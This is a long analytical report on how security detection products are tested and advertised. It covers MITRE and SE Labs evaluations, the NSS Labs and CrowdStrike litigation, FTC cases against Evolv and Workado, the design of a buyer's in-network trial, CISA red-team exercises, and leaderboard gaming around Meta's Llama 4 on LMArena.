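MITRE promised changes for 2026, including the return of the vendor forum. In a notice for a March information session, the MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026) advertised "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results". Common scoring would make it harder for each vendor to choose the count that suits it best. The notice doesn't explain what control vendors previously had over results. MITRE does not appear to have published any results from the 2026 round by early December. It released the previous year's on 10 December, so they are not yet late by that standard.

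### What voluntary participation does to the evidence

When vendors can choose whether to enter, the published results cover only those that did. Suppose that ten products would detect 95% of an attack and ten others 75%, an average of 85%. If six of the weaker products don't enter, the average rises to 89% even though no product has improved. Only eight of the 19 vendors in MITRE's 2024 round returned in 2025, and three others joined them. A change in the average between those rounds would be very weak evidence of a change across the industry.

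Shen and colleagues placed two of the missing vendors, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, among the best performers of the 2020 round. A buyer therefore can't infer a good or bad result from a vendor's absence. CrowdStrike sat out the 2024 round, the first with false-alarm figures, and its perfect score in 2025 is not evidence of how it would have done in 2024.

Because entry is voluntary, vendors also have some influence over the test. MITRE needs participants, and if a round embarrasses too many of them, fewer may enter the next year. The revived forum could correct real faults, such as the test that MITRE had to drop in 2025, but it could also produce an easier test. Average scores could rise in 2026 in either case, so buyers will be able to tell the difference only by looking at what MITRE changes.

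The arrangement also has benefits. Vendors that cooperate can set up their products properly, and Clancy considers it part of the test's purpose that vendors improve their products beforehand and after seeing the results. TechSpective's *MITRE Doesn't Pick Winners* (2025) notes that the process has at times encouraged "teaching to the test". Preparation is useful if it makes products better against real attackers, but for a buyer estimating everyday performance, it means that the result is closer to a best case.

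### SE Labs' PIVOT programme

SE Labs, a British laboratory, announced a new test called PIVOT on 15 September 2026. The participating vendors include Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). Testing began in July and was due to end in October, with results expected in January 2027.

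PIVOT's testers imitate state-backed and criminal groups and follow each attack from beginning to end. SE Labs says the results will distinguish three outcomes: the product only noticed the attack, stopped it before serious harm was possible, or raised an alarm while the attacker moved further into the network. If the published report keeps these outcomes separate, it will avoid much of the confusion that comes from counting substeps, though a vendor could still advertise only its detection figure.

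Before publication, SE Labs will give the underlying evidence to analysts at Forrester and at Gartner, another research firm, who can add their own interpretation. This is a useful check on scoring and on exaggerated summaries. In its analysis of the 2025 MITRE results, for example, Forrester pointed out the blocked harmless activity that Cybereason's announcement did not mention. The analysts will be less able to correct an unrepresentative choice of attacks, because the testing will be over.

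Palo Alto Networks' decision to join PIVOT suggests that a shortage of engineers was not its only reason for leaving MITRE's evaluation, although PIVOT may demand less of their time. PIVOT is also voluntary, so it has the same problem of missing vendors. A more important question is whether a vendor can still withdraw once it knows its result. SE Labs ran a private pilot with Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and Trend Micro, and has promised to publish every vendor's full results from the main test. Poireault does not name Cisco or Trend Micro among the participants, though that list may be incomplete. If they are missing in January, buyers won't know whether their pilot results were part of the reason.

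## The law on testing, publishing and advertising

A vendor can decline to enter MITRE's evaluations or PIVOT, but a laboratory might still obtain its product and test it without permission. The laboratory's right to do this and publish the result depends partly on the licence, the contract a customer accepts when buying or installing the software. American courts have heard several disputes over such tests, but none ruled on whether a test's results were correct.

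### Licences that forbid testing

Some licences forbid customers from publishing benchmark results, comparing the product with a rival's or letting anyone else use it. New York's attorney general challenged one such restriction in a case against Network Associates, which sold antivirus and firewall software under the McAfee name. FindLaw's *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc* reproduces the January 2003 decision.

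Network Associates had told customers, in a notice on many of its disks and on its download page, not to publish reviews or disclose benchmark results without its consent. In 1999, the online magazine Network World Fusion apparently asked for permission to include the company's Gauntlet firewall in a comparison of six products. Network Associates refused, and the magazine reviewed it anyway. When the firewall did poorly, the company protested and quoted the notice.

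The attorney general won, but on narrow grounds. The notice called its terms "rules and regulations", while the licence contained no restriction on reviews and said it was the entire agreement. The judge reasoned that the notice could lead customers to think some law or outside authority prohibited reviews. That made the wording deceptive under New York law, because a statement need only be capable of misleading people. The judge banned the notice and ordered the company to give the attorney general 30 days' warning before using any other language that restricted reviews. The state sought 50 cents for each copy sold with the notice, but the judge postponed any penalty until the company had counted the copies.

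The judge did not decide whether a vendor could put a clearly worded ban in the licence itself. Network Associates submitted other companies' licences to show that the industry accepted bans on publishing benchmarks. It had also written a milder notice asking testers to contact the company first to make sure they had the current version. This request is reasonable because a test of an outdated version can mislead buyers, and it gives the vendor no veto over the result.

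### CrowdStrike's attempt to block a report

NSS Labs, a test laboratory in Austin, Texas, did private tests, in which a vendor paid for a confidential report on its own product, and public tests, in which the laboratory compared several products and sold the results. CrowdStrike hired the laboratory in April 2016 for a private test of Falcon. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs. Inc*, CrowdStrike considered the private test inaccurate, and NSS Labs did further testing to address its complaints. While they were discussing a third round, apparently in January 2017, the laboratory announced that it would also test Falcon publicly. It got the software through Constellation, a company that had a contract with CrowdStrike to use Falcon.

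CrowdStrike sued on 10 February 2017, four days before the start of the RSA Conference, a major security industry event where NSS Labs planned to present its results. It asked the court to block publication and made three legal claims:

- **Breach of contract.** The agreement for the private test barred NSS Labs from keeping CrowdStrike's confidential information to perform a public one. CrowdStrike argued that this ruled out any public test. The judge was not convinced that the laboratory had used confidential information. It might have broken a promise to return or destroy the software, but CrowdStrike could seek money for that later.
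- **Interference with a customer's contract.** CrowdStrike's standard terms forbade customers to give third parties access to Falcon and prohibited "any competitive analysis". The judge saw no evidence that NSS Labs knew of Constellation's contract. If anyone had broken that contract, it was Constellation, and a court order could not prevent something that had already happened.
- **Theft of trade secrets.** NSS Labs had run a "black box" test, which exposes a product to attacks and records how it responds without examining how it works. The judge read the report and found no trade secrets in it.

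The judge also compared the harm to each side. CrowdStrike could publicly correct a wrong result, but NSS Labs' business would be at risk if vendors could stop a report whenever they disputed its methods. Even a temporary ban could make the results worthless, because buyers have little interest in tests of old products. The judge saw a strong public interest in publication and cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids terms in standard contracts that restrict customers' assessments of a product's performance.

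The decision favoured the laboratory but left vendors considerable power to discourage tests. The judge did not say whether the 2016 law voided CrowdStrike's ban on competitive analysis. A customer who lends software to a laboratory could therefore still be sued for breach of contract. A laboratory that had itself accepted the vendor's terms would be in a weaker position than NSS Labs was.

### The "caution" rating and its retraction

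NSS Labs published its report at the conference. The report ranked CrowdStrike's Falcon 12th of 13 products and rated it "caution", according to the Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*. CrowdStrike had refused to take part. Cylance, which came third, issued a press release about its "recommended" rating. The full comparison cost $2,500.

When weighing the harm to NSS Labs, the judge referred to its results as "likely true". The judge had to decide within days, without full evidence, whether to block the report, and did not rule on whether the results were accurate. CrowdStrike argued that the two private reports showed the public one to be wrong, but the private reports were confidential, so buyers could not compare them with the public one.

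CrowdStrike and NSS Labs settled in May 2019, before any court had examined the test itself. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reports that NSS Labs withdrew the result and apologised. NSS Labs said its testing had been incomplete and Falcon "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled".

If Falcon's blocking features were off, its poor protection score is weak evidence of how the product performed for customers. This explanation is specific and plausible, but NSS Labs gave it as part of a confidential settlement, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have said the same without a lawsuit. The retraction also doesn't show that Falcon deserved a good rating. The closest independent check is a comparison that Bitdefender commissioned from AV-Comparatives. It began nine months after the NSS Labs report and ran Falcon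 at maximum settings. Falcon came fourth of nine products in one part and sixth in the other two, which suggests it was in the middle of the field, although it may have changed since the report.

The correction came 27 months after the report. The judge had reasoned that a delayed report would be of little use because products change quickly, and the same is true of a delayed correction. By 2019, few buyers would still have been choosing between the versions tested in early 2017.

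Tyz Law Group, which represented CrowdStrike, says in *Injunction & Public Apology* that less than a year after the settlement, the firm won an action to enforce it, with an injunction and an award of legal fees. The firm does not explain how NSS Labs had broken the agreement. As the firm describes it, the ruling was about whether NSS Labs had kept its promises, so it is not further evidence of how well Falcon worked.

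### The boycott lawsuit

In September 2018, NSS Labs had itself sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO under antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. *NSS Labs, Inc. v. Symantec Corporation*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the allegations. NSS Labs alleged that CrowdStrike's chief technology officer organised a meeting of vendors in San Francisco in February 2017, where they agreed that AMTSO would adopt a testing standard and that they would refuse to deal with any laboratory that did not follow it. It also accused vendors of conspiring to write licences that forbade comparative tests. AMTSO adopted its standard in May 2018, and a Symantec employee told its members by email that Symantec would not deal with testers who ignored it.

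NSS Labs refused to follow the standard because it requires a laboratory to show vendors its test plan in advance, which NSS Labs believed would let them tailor their products to the test. The standard's introduction argues that tests are more likely to be fair if laboratories and vendors communicate about the product and the method. Vendors could prepare for the test if the plan listed the exact samples, but would gain much less from a plan that gave only dates and general types of attack. NSS Labs' retraction also supports AMTSO's argument, because a vendor that had checked the set-up could have pointed out that its product's blocking features were off. But this check requires the vendor's cooperation, and CrowdStrike had refused to take part.

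The case then depended partly on how AMTSO makes decisions. US courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others by their effect on competition, which makes the plaintiff's case harder to prove. A 2004 law exempts standards organisations from the first, stricter rule if their procedures meet certain conditions, including a balance of interests. AMTSO said it qualified.

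The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) urged the court to require AMTSO to prove that its procedures were balanced. AMTSO had conceded that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. The department noted that a rule requiring, say, 70% of the votes does not ensure consensus if one group holds nearly all of them. It took no position on whether vendors had boycotted NSS Labs. Schwabe, the law firm that represented AMTSO, warned that the exemption would be of little use if organisations had to go to trial to prove that they qualified for it.

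Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the complaint in August 2019 without deciding whether AMTSO was exempt. She gave other reasons:

- ESET had voted against the standard. NSS Labs had not alleged that ESET attended the San Francisco meeting or that its licences restricted testing.
- AMTSO had only adopted a voluntary standard by a vote of its members. It sold no security products and hired no laboratories, so it was unclear how it could have joined a boycott.
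- The standard gave a plausible explanation of how it could improve testing, so the stricter rule did not apply.
- NSS Labs had not properly defined the markets affected, shown that the defendants had power in them, or explained how its own losses harmed competition. The judge could not tell whether Symantec and ESET made up 1% or 100% of the vendors that might hire the laboratory.

These faults were in the complaint, and the judge made no findings about what the vendors had done. At this stage, a judge takes the alleged facts as true and asks whether they would be a violation. Symantec did not dispute the alleged conspiracy for the purposes of its motion. The judge allowed NSS Labs to revise its complaint.

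NSS Labs filed a new complaint on 31 August, and the defendants again asked the judge to dismiss it. In December, before she ruled, NSS Labs (2019) withdrew the case "without prejudice", which left it free to sue again. SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET* quotes Jason Brvenik, the laboratory's chief executive, as saying that AMTSO had become "more fair and balanced in its structure", and AMTSO as calling the lawsuit "disruptive, expensive, and without merit". AMTSO did not comment on whether it had changed anything. No court has decided whether vendors may jointly refuse to work with a laboratory that rejects AMTSO's standard.

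### The end of NSS Labs

NSS Labs closed on 15 October 2020 and blamed the pandemic. SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil* (2020) quotes former employees as saying the company was in financial trouble well before then. A private equity firm, Consecutive, had quietly bought it in October 2019. Some of the former employees thought the antitrust case had been unwinnable and probably expensive, but they did not know how much the company had spent on lawyers.

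Dark Reading's *NSS Labs' Abrupt Shutdown Leaves Many Unanswered Questions* (2020) gives further explanations for the closure. Vikram Phatak, a former chief executive, blamed "internal strife" at Consecutive and said that developing a software product alongside the testing business had been a mistake. One former employee said that vendors, who provided most of the laboratory's revenue, had come to see its tests as opaque and unreliable. Because the closure has several possible causes, it is weak evidence that publishing bad results ruins a laboratory.

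NSS Labs did face financial pressure, though. Bob Walder, the founder, said that vendors paid for private tests while NSS Labs paid for its group tests itself, so it depended on income from companies whose products it might rate badly. In 2019, it began hiding the names of vendors that received low scores or "caution" ratings in its endpoint test, which Brvenik called "promote, not demote". If NSS Labs had done this in 2017, buyers would not have seen Falcon's rating, and CrowdStrike would have had much less reason to sue. NSS Labs later called that result inaccurate, but the same policy would also hide bad results that were correct.

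### Evidence behind advertised accuracy

A vendor accused of false advertising has to defend its own figure, whereas a laboratory sued by a vendor has to defend its test result. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims, including those a company made without adequate evidence at the time, so an accuracy figure can be unlawful even if nobody has proved it wrong.

Two recent cases concerned detectors for things other than malware. Evolv sells scanners used to check people entering schools, stadiums and hospitals for weapons. Workado sold a program meant to tell whether a person or an AI model wrote a text.

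| Product | Advertised | Measured or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Evolv Express | detects all weapons | caught 58% of knives in a stadium test |
| Evolv Express | ignores harmless personal items | false-alarm rate of up to 50% at a higher sensitivity |
| Workado AI Content Detector | 98% accurate | 53% accurate on text that was not academic |

In November 2024, the FTC accused Evolv of making false or unsupported claims, including that its scanners were more accurate than metal detectors and cut labour costs by 70%. In October 2022, a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student at school. Staff then raised the sensitivity, which doubled the false-alarm rate to 50%, according to Gizmodo's *Feds Say Evolv Is Over-Hyping AI Tech in Gun Detectors*. At that rate, a school with 1,000 unarmed students would have to stop about 500 of them every morning. The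 scanner might catch more weapons at this setting, but it would lose most of its advertised advantage over a metal detector. Evolv's two claims were therefore misleading when made together, as it would be to advertise a detection rate measured at one threshold alongside a false-alarm rate measured at another.

The FTC's complaint also objected to how Evolv had described a test, according to the summary in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024). Evolv had advertised a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as the work of a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped to design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. NBC Chicago reports that Evolv released a 25-page version, in which the scanner did relatively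 well. A 52-page version became public only because someone released it by mistake. It contained the 58% figure for knives and showed that the scanner had caught most guns but missed two very small handguns.

A vendor may commission a test and advertise the result. The FTC objected that Evolv had hidden its role in the testing. AV-Comparatives, by contrast, disclosed Bitdefender's role in the comparison that Bitdefender commissioned.

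Evolv settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. Evolv said that the FTC had challenged only its past marketing, not the "core efficacy" of its products. The case did concern marketing, but the FTC alleged that the scanners did not perform as advertised. The order bars Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy, false-alarm rate or test results. It let some schools cancel their contracts but did not require refunds. As Ferguson explains, the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC cannot recover money for past violations under the provision it used here. A company that exaggerates may therefore keep what it has earned, at least in cases under that provision.

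Workado's accuracy claim failed because its model's training data differed from the text it was used on, a problem that also affects malware detectors. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) says the company claimed 98% accuracy on all types of text, although its model had learned to classify only academic writing. Its customers mostly submitted marketing text.

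The measured figure of 53% is also ambiguous. An FTC official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss", which would be true if it correctly classified 53% of an equal mix of human and AI texts. But the FTC's analysis describes the 53% as accuracy on AI-generated text, which would make it a detection rate. Comparing a detection rate with a coin toss also requires the false-alarm rate, which the FTC did not give. A program that caught 53% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones would be far better than a coin toss. Either way, 53% is much too low to support the advertised 98%.

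The final order, which the FTC approved in August 2025, requires Workado to have "competent and reliable evidence" before it makes any claim about how well such a product works. Workado must also keep that evidence and, according to the FTC's analysis, publish a description of it within a day of making the claim. The order binds only Workado, but a similar duty on security vendors would give buyers much of the information they now have to ask for. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

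### The FTC's position in 2026

As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have brought a comparable case over the accuracy of a malware or intrusion detector. The closest of its other recent cases concerned IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software. Akin's *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices* reports that the FTC accused IntelliVision of claiming, without evidence, that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates.

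The agency has since become more reluctant to restrict AI products in some respects. In December 2025, it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce fake customer reviews. JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* quotes Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, who objected to condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". That reasoning protects companies whose customers might misuse a product, but not a company that exaggerates its own product's accuracy. Mufarrige himself had compared Workado's detector to a coin toss.

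In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the statement deals with developers who alter their models' output in response to state laws, whereas the agency's earlier AI cases mostly concerned claims about what a product could do. The statement has little to do with detection rates.

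The FTC still seems to require evidence for advertising claims. It brought and completed the Workado case after the change of administration in January 2025, and Ferguson, who supported the complaint against Evolv in full, now chairs the agency. A security vendor that advertises "stops 99% of threats" based on one test of common malware would be open to the same objection as Workado, that its evidence covers less than its claim. The vendor could largely avoid that objection by stating the test, the date and the kinds of attack beside the figure.

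## Running a trial in the buyer's own network

Even a claim that states its test, date and kinds of attack may describe results from someone else's network. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) includes an interview with a security manager whose customer sold folding tables. Every sale of a "drop table" set off an alarm for SQL injection, because those words are also a database command. A laboratory test is unlikely to include that shop's orders among its harmless items.

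A trial in the buyer's own network can measure three things that public tests mostly can't: how often the product raises false alarms on the company's own software, how much work its alarms create for staff, and how far detection declines between updates. It is a much weaker test of overall detection, because few real attacks will happen during the trial. The buyer should first check that the licence allows the comparison.

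### Setting the rules

The buyer should write down the claim and the pass mark before anyone sees a result. "Fewer false alarms than our present product" is too vague because it doesn't specify how many fewer, which alarms count or which settings apply. A vendor with a disappointing result could then suggest a different measure, and a buyer who has already spent months on the trial might accept it.

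The vendor's engineers will usually want to adjust the product to the network. Two weeks is reasonable for this. The settings should then stay fixed, because they affect analysts' workload as well as detection. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, found that rules matching a general characteristic of malicious behaviour significantly increased that workload.

The new product then runs in report-only mode, raising alarms but blocking nothing, while the existing product keeps protecting the same computers. A false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time but doesn't stop anyone else from working, and an unusually busy week affects both products. Two endpoint products on one computer can interfere with each other, so trying the combination on a few machines first is sensible. If they conflict, the buyer can randomly assign each computer to one product.

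The existing product may block a malicious file before the new one inspects it, so the live trial can't compare detection fairly. The buyer needs a separate test with malware samples on isolated computers, each running only one product.

The trial should last long enough to include several updates of the detector's model. Each week the buyer tests samples that first appeared that week and notes the model's version. The buyer can then estimate drift by comparing the results just after an update with those just before the next one. A longer trial is also more likely to include a large software installation or the end of a financial quarter, either of which could cause false alarms that would not occur in a quiet fortnight.

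### The 48 files

In 2017, a prospective Cylance customer tested the company's product and several rivals on 48 malware samples that Cylance had supplied. Cylance's product flagged all 48, and the rivals missed some. The engineer who ran the test looked more closely at the files and began to suspect that Cylance had chosen samples only its own product would flag.

SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry* says in one place that nine of the files were harmless and in another that seven were. The original Ars Technica article, which SecurityWeek quotes, reports that nine files were in question and that tests by the customer, Ars Technica and other researchers showed only two contained malware, so seven were harmless.

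Cylance's product flagged all 48 files, including seven broken samples that were harmless, and scored 100%. If the other 41 files were all malicious, a rival that flagged only those would have made no mistakes but scored 85%. SecurityWeek reported a false positive rate of just over 14.5%, but seven out of 48 is the share of Cylance's alarms that were wrong. The false positive rate is the share of harmless files flagged, which was 100%. Still, a buyer can learn almost nothing from seven broken samples about how the product would treat ordinary software.

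Cylance's *the truth on broken samples* (2017) denied any attempt to rig the test. The company had been automatically altering known malware to see how products handled unfamiliar files, and the process sometimes produced files that no longer ran. Some of these reached customers, "but only by accident". Cylance said it had corrected the process months earlier and now checked that each sample worked before sharing it.

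This explanation is plausible. A model that reads a file without running it may still recognise malware in a broken copy, while a product that watches behaviour has no malicious behaviour to detect. Flagging such a file would do a customer little harm, but it should not count as protection. The accident still favoured Cylance, and a vendor has less reason to investigate samples that only its rivals miss. Vikram Phatak, then head of NSS Labs, defended Cylance's approach but called the execution "problematic".

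Cylance itself advised buyers to collect samples from several sources and check that they run. A tester who spoke to SecurityWeek anonymously listed four sources: vendors, VirusTotal, third parties such as large corporations, and the tester's own monitoring of current attacks. Most buyers cannot safely monitor attacks themselves, but they can pay a laboratory for recent samples or use files from their own past incidents. Someone other than the vendor should confirm that each sample works by running it on an isolated, unprotected computer.

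Buyers should also check who wrote their test procedure. *Next-Generation Anti-Malware Testing For Dummies*, by Skipper, Gottlieb and Miller (2018), appeared in a "Cylance Special Edition". Skipper had led product testing at Cylance, and Gottlieb had sold its products.

### What analysts count as a false alarm

False alarms are hard to count because the people who deal with them use the term in different ways. Most of these people work in security operations centres, the teams that monitor a company's alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 of these workers and interviewed 21 at seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms and two disagreed. One interviewee said that 99% of the alarms were false.

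An earlier study, *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), had interviewed 18 people, who did not consider false alarms a serious problem. Alahmadi and colleagues found a likely reason for the contradiction. Analysts distinguish a false alarm, where nothing relevant to security happened, from a "benign trigger", where the tool correctly detected what it was set to detect but the company had a legitimate reason for it. For instance, a tool may report an outdated version of Java on a machine that needs it for an old program. The 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers.

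A trial should count benign triggers and false alarms separately. Both take up analysts' time, but the buyer can often silence a benign trigger with a rule or remove its cause, while a false alarm is a fault in the product. If the trial counts them together, a vendor can dismiss its product's mistakes as peculiarities of the buyer's network.

These interviews are better evidence of how analysts think than of how often alarms are false. Managers helped recruit the participants in the study by Alahmadi and colleagues, and five of the seven centres were in Britain. Only two of the 20 people surveyed said they used tools based on machine learning.

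Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at an American supercomputing centre with a security team of nine. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 49% of the alerts were benign triggers, at least 27% were attacks that failed, and 0.01% were connected with successful attacks. The centre's network is unusually open to outsiders, and its staff wrote the rules that generated its alerts, so a company with an endpoint detector based on machine learning should expect different proportions.

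The study also shows why a trial should group related alerts before counting them. In one attack, a single hijacked server set off 1,069 alerts of the same kind. A trial should also account for missed attacks, because the network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

Someone has to classify each alarm, and analysts make mistakes. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at one European security operations centre six past cases each and half an hour to judge them. The analysts were right in 60 of 72 judgements (83%), but gave a correct explanation for only 22 of those 60. The paper is also inconsistent about the correct answer for one case. Its summary lists the case as a false alarm, while a footnote calls it a true alarm because the machine involved should never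 have produced that traffic.

Disputed alarms therefore need more than one judge. If three analysts are each right 83% of the time and err independently, the majority will be right 92% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because a difficult case can mislead all three. The buyer's own analysts are a good choice. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites an earlier simulation in which knowledge of the particular network improved decisions more than general expertise did.

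The judges should not know which product raised the alarm, since they may favor the familiar one or hope to get the new one. A colleague can copy the evidence into a common format, remove the product names and mix the two products' alarms together. The vendor may submit evidence about a disputed alarm but should not have a vote.

The buyer should also record how long each alarm takes to resolve and how many are never investigated. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls the share of alarms that receive no decision the "uninvestigated rate". If a product raises so many alarms that staff ignore a third of them, its detection rate overstates its value to that company. Analysts as well as managers should assess the workload, because Kokulu and colleagues found that the two groups disagreed about their centres' problems.

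### A plan with numbers

In an example with invented numbers, a company with 4,000 computers runs a trial on 400 of them, chosen at random from every department, for 12 weeks after the initial adjustments. Repeated alarms about the same program count as one. Based on past records, the company expects its existing product to raise 300 alarms during the trial: 120 false alarms, 170 benign triggers and 10 about real attacks. At 20 minutes each, these would take analysts 100 hours. If the new product raises as many, analysts will spend about 17 hours a week on alarms from both products.

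The company also tests both products on 25 new malware samples a week, or 300 in total. The vendor updates its model every four weeks, so the trial covers three complete update cycles.

How small a difference could this trial reveal? If the products are expected to make *A* and *B* mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the difference between the two counts will typically vary by about √(*A* + *B*) through chance alone. For an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference has to be about

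2.8 × √(*A* + *B*).

With 120 and 80 false alarms, the formula gives 39.6, just under the actual difference of 40. The trial could therefore probably detect a reduction of one third. The same formula gives approximate limits for missed samples:

| Comparison | Starting point | Smallest change the trial would probably reveal |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, new product against existing one | 120 | down to 80 or up to 168 |
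| Detection of 300 samples, new product against existing one | 95% | up to 99% |
| New product's detection in the last week before an update, against the first week after one (75 samples each) | 96% | down to 80% |

A reasonable pass mark would be at least 28 fewer false alarms than the existing product. A new product that was no better would pass by luck about 4% of the time, and one with a true false alarm rate a third lower would pass about 81% of the time. The company also needs a limit on missed malware, such as 20 of the 300 samples, because a product that never raised an alarm would meet the first condition.

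Ten real attacks are too few to compare the products' detection reliably. Even if the new product caught nothing that the existing one missed, it would have to miss six of the ten before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference. John Shaw of Sophos told SecurityWeek that it was "close to impossible" for a single customer to run a realistic test with statistically significant results. The planned trial supports his claim as far as detection is concerned, since it could easily fail to reveal an improvement from 95% to 98%. False alarms, however, are common enough for a medium-sized company to measure usefully.

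The calculation assumes that false alarms occur independently. If one faulty update makes a product flag 30 different programs on the same day, those are closer to one mistake than to 30, and the trial is less sensitive than calculated. But if both products wrongly flag many of the same programs, those mistakes cancel out and the trial can detect a smaller difference. Doubling the length of the trial would reduce the smallest detectable percentage difference in false alarms by only about 30%.

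### An exercise with authorised testers

Samples can't show how a product handles an intruder who moves from one computer to another. To find out, the company can hire testers to carry out an exercise. A written agreement should state the dates, the systems the testers may touch, the harm they must avoid and who can stop the exercise. A few contacts need to know about it, but the analysts on duty shouldn't be told.

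The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs such exercises for organisations that ask for them. In August 2026, it described two it had run at the same time with nearly identical methods, one at a provider of government services and one at a water utility. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated*, reports that CISA's testers got into workstations at both by sending deceptive emails. The utility's staff isolated the three affected workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The government services provider neither detected nor contained the intrusion.

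The utility's success was limited. Its contacts gave the testers the access they would have had if undetected, so that the exercise could continue. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) notes that the testers eventually gained full control of both networks and reached cloud accounts in both. The utility's staff isolated another machine when the testers tried to reach the network that controls the utility's equipment.

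Organisation A's failure had causes beyond its detection software. Its endpoint products had raised alerts about the testers, but rated them low or medium severity, and the alerts were mixed in with thousands of false alarms, some rated more severe. According to *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026), staff looked at some of the genuine alerts, couldn't work out who owned the system or what it did, and closed them as false alarms. The organisation had several security teams with different endpoint products, and none could see what the others saw.

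A test that counted only alerts would have credited Organisation A's software with a detection. The exercise also measured whether someone noticed the alert, understood it and had the authority to act. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, an account of an earlier exercise, likewise describes the purpose as assessing an organisation's detection and response. The 2026 results therefore can't show that the utility had the better detector. Organisation A's product may still be partly to blame, since false alarms and poor severity ratings make it harder for staff to find the real attack.

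Alahmadi and colleagues describe a similar case from 2013, when attackers stole credit card data from the retailer Target. A new malware detector raised an alarm, and staff in Bangalore passed it on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off.

A buyer can separate how quickly a product detects an attack from how quickly staff respond by recording when each product raised its first useful alarm, when an analyst opened it and when someone isolated the computer. The alarm time helps to compare the products. The other two times depend heavily on the buyer's staff and procedures, and a new product may not improve them.

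## Checking AI capability claims in the light of this record

Developers of general AI models usually support their claims with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Benchmark testing has many of the same faults as security testing, but the claims often differ. Claims about detectors concern a rate, such as the share of malware caught, so a single catch is almost no evidence, while one genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something at all. A security vendor's figure, if wrong, is usually too high, but a model's score can also be far below what the model can do.

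### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena runs the Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by popular vote. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) describes how visitors send a question to two anonymous models and pick the answer they prefer. The site converts these votes into Elo scores, which are also used in chess. A lead of 100 points means voters should prefer the higher-ranked model about 64% of the time.

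When Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, quoted a warning that Meta had not released this version. LMArena then added the publicly downloadable version, which came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

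Meta's case resembles that of Qihoo 360, which in 2015 sent antivirus laboratories a configuration that few of its users had. Meta was more open, since it called its version experimental. But Qihoo's users could have switched to the tested settings, whereas nobody outside Meta could have used the model that scored 1417.

In the statement Willison reproduced, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's answers were consistently longer, more heavily formatted and often contained emoticons. Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* called this reply evasive, but pointed out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models.

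*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that the problem went beyond one model. It found that a few developers could test many private variants (27 in one case), publish the best score and withdraw others. SE Labs refuses to publish comparisons sponsored by a competitor, partly because of similar doubts about unpublished attempts.

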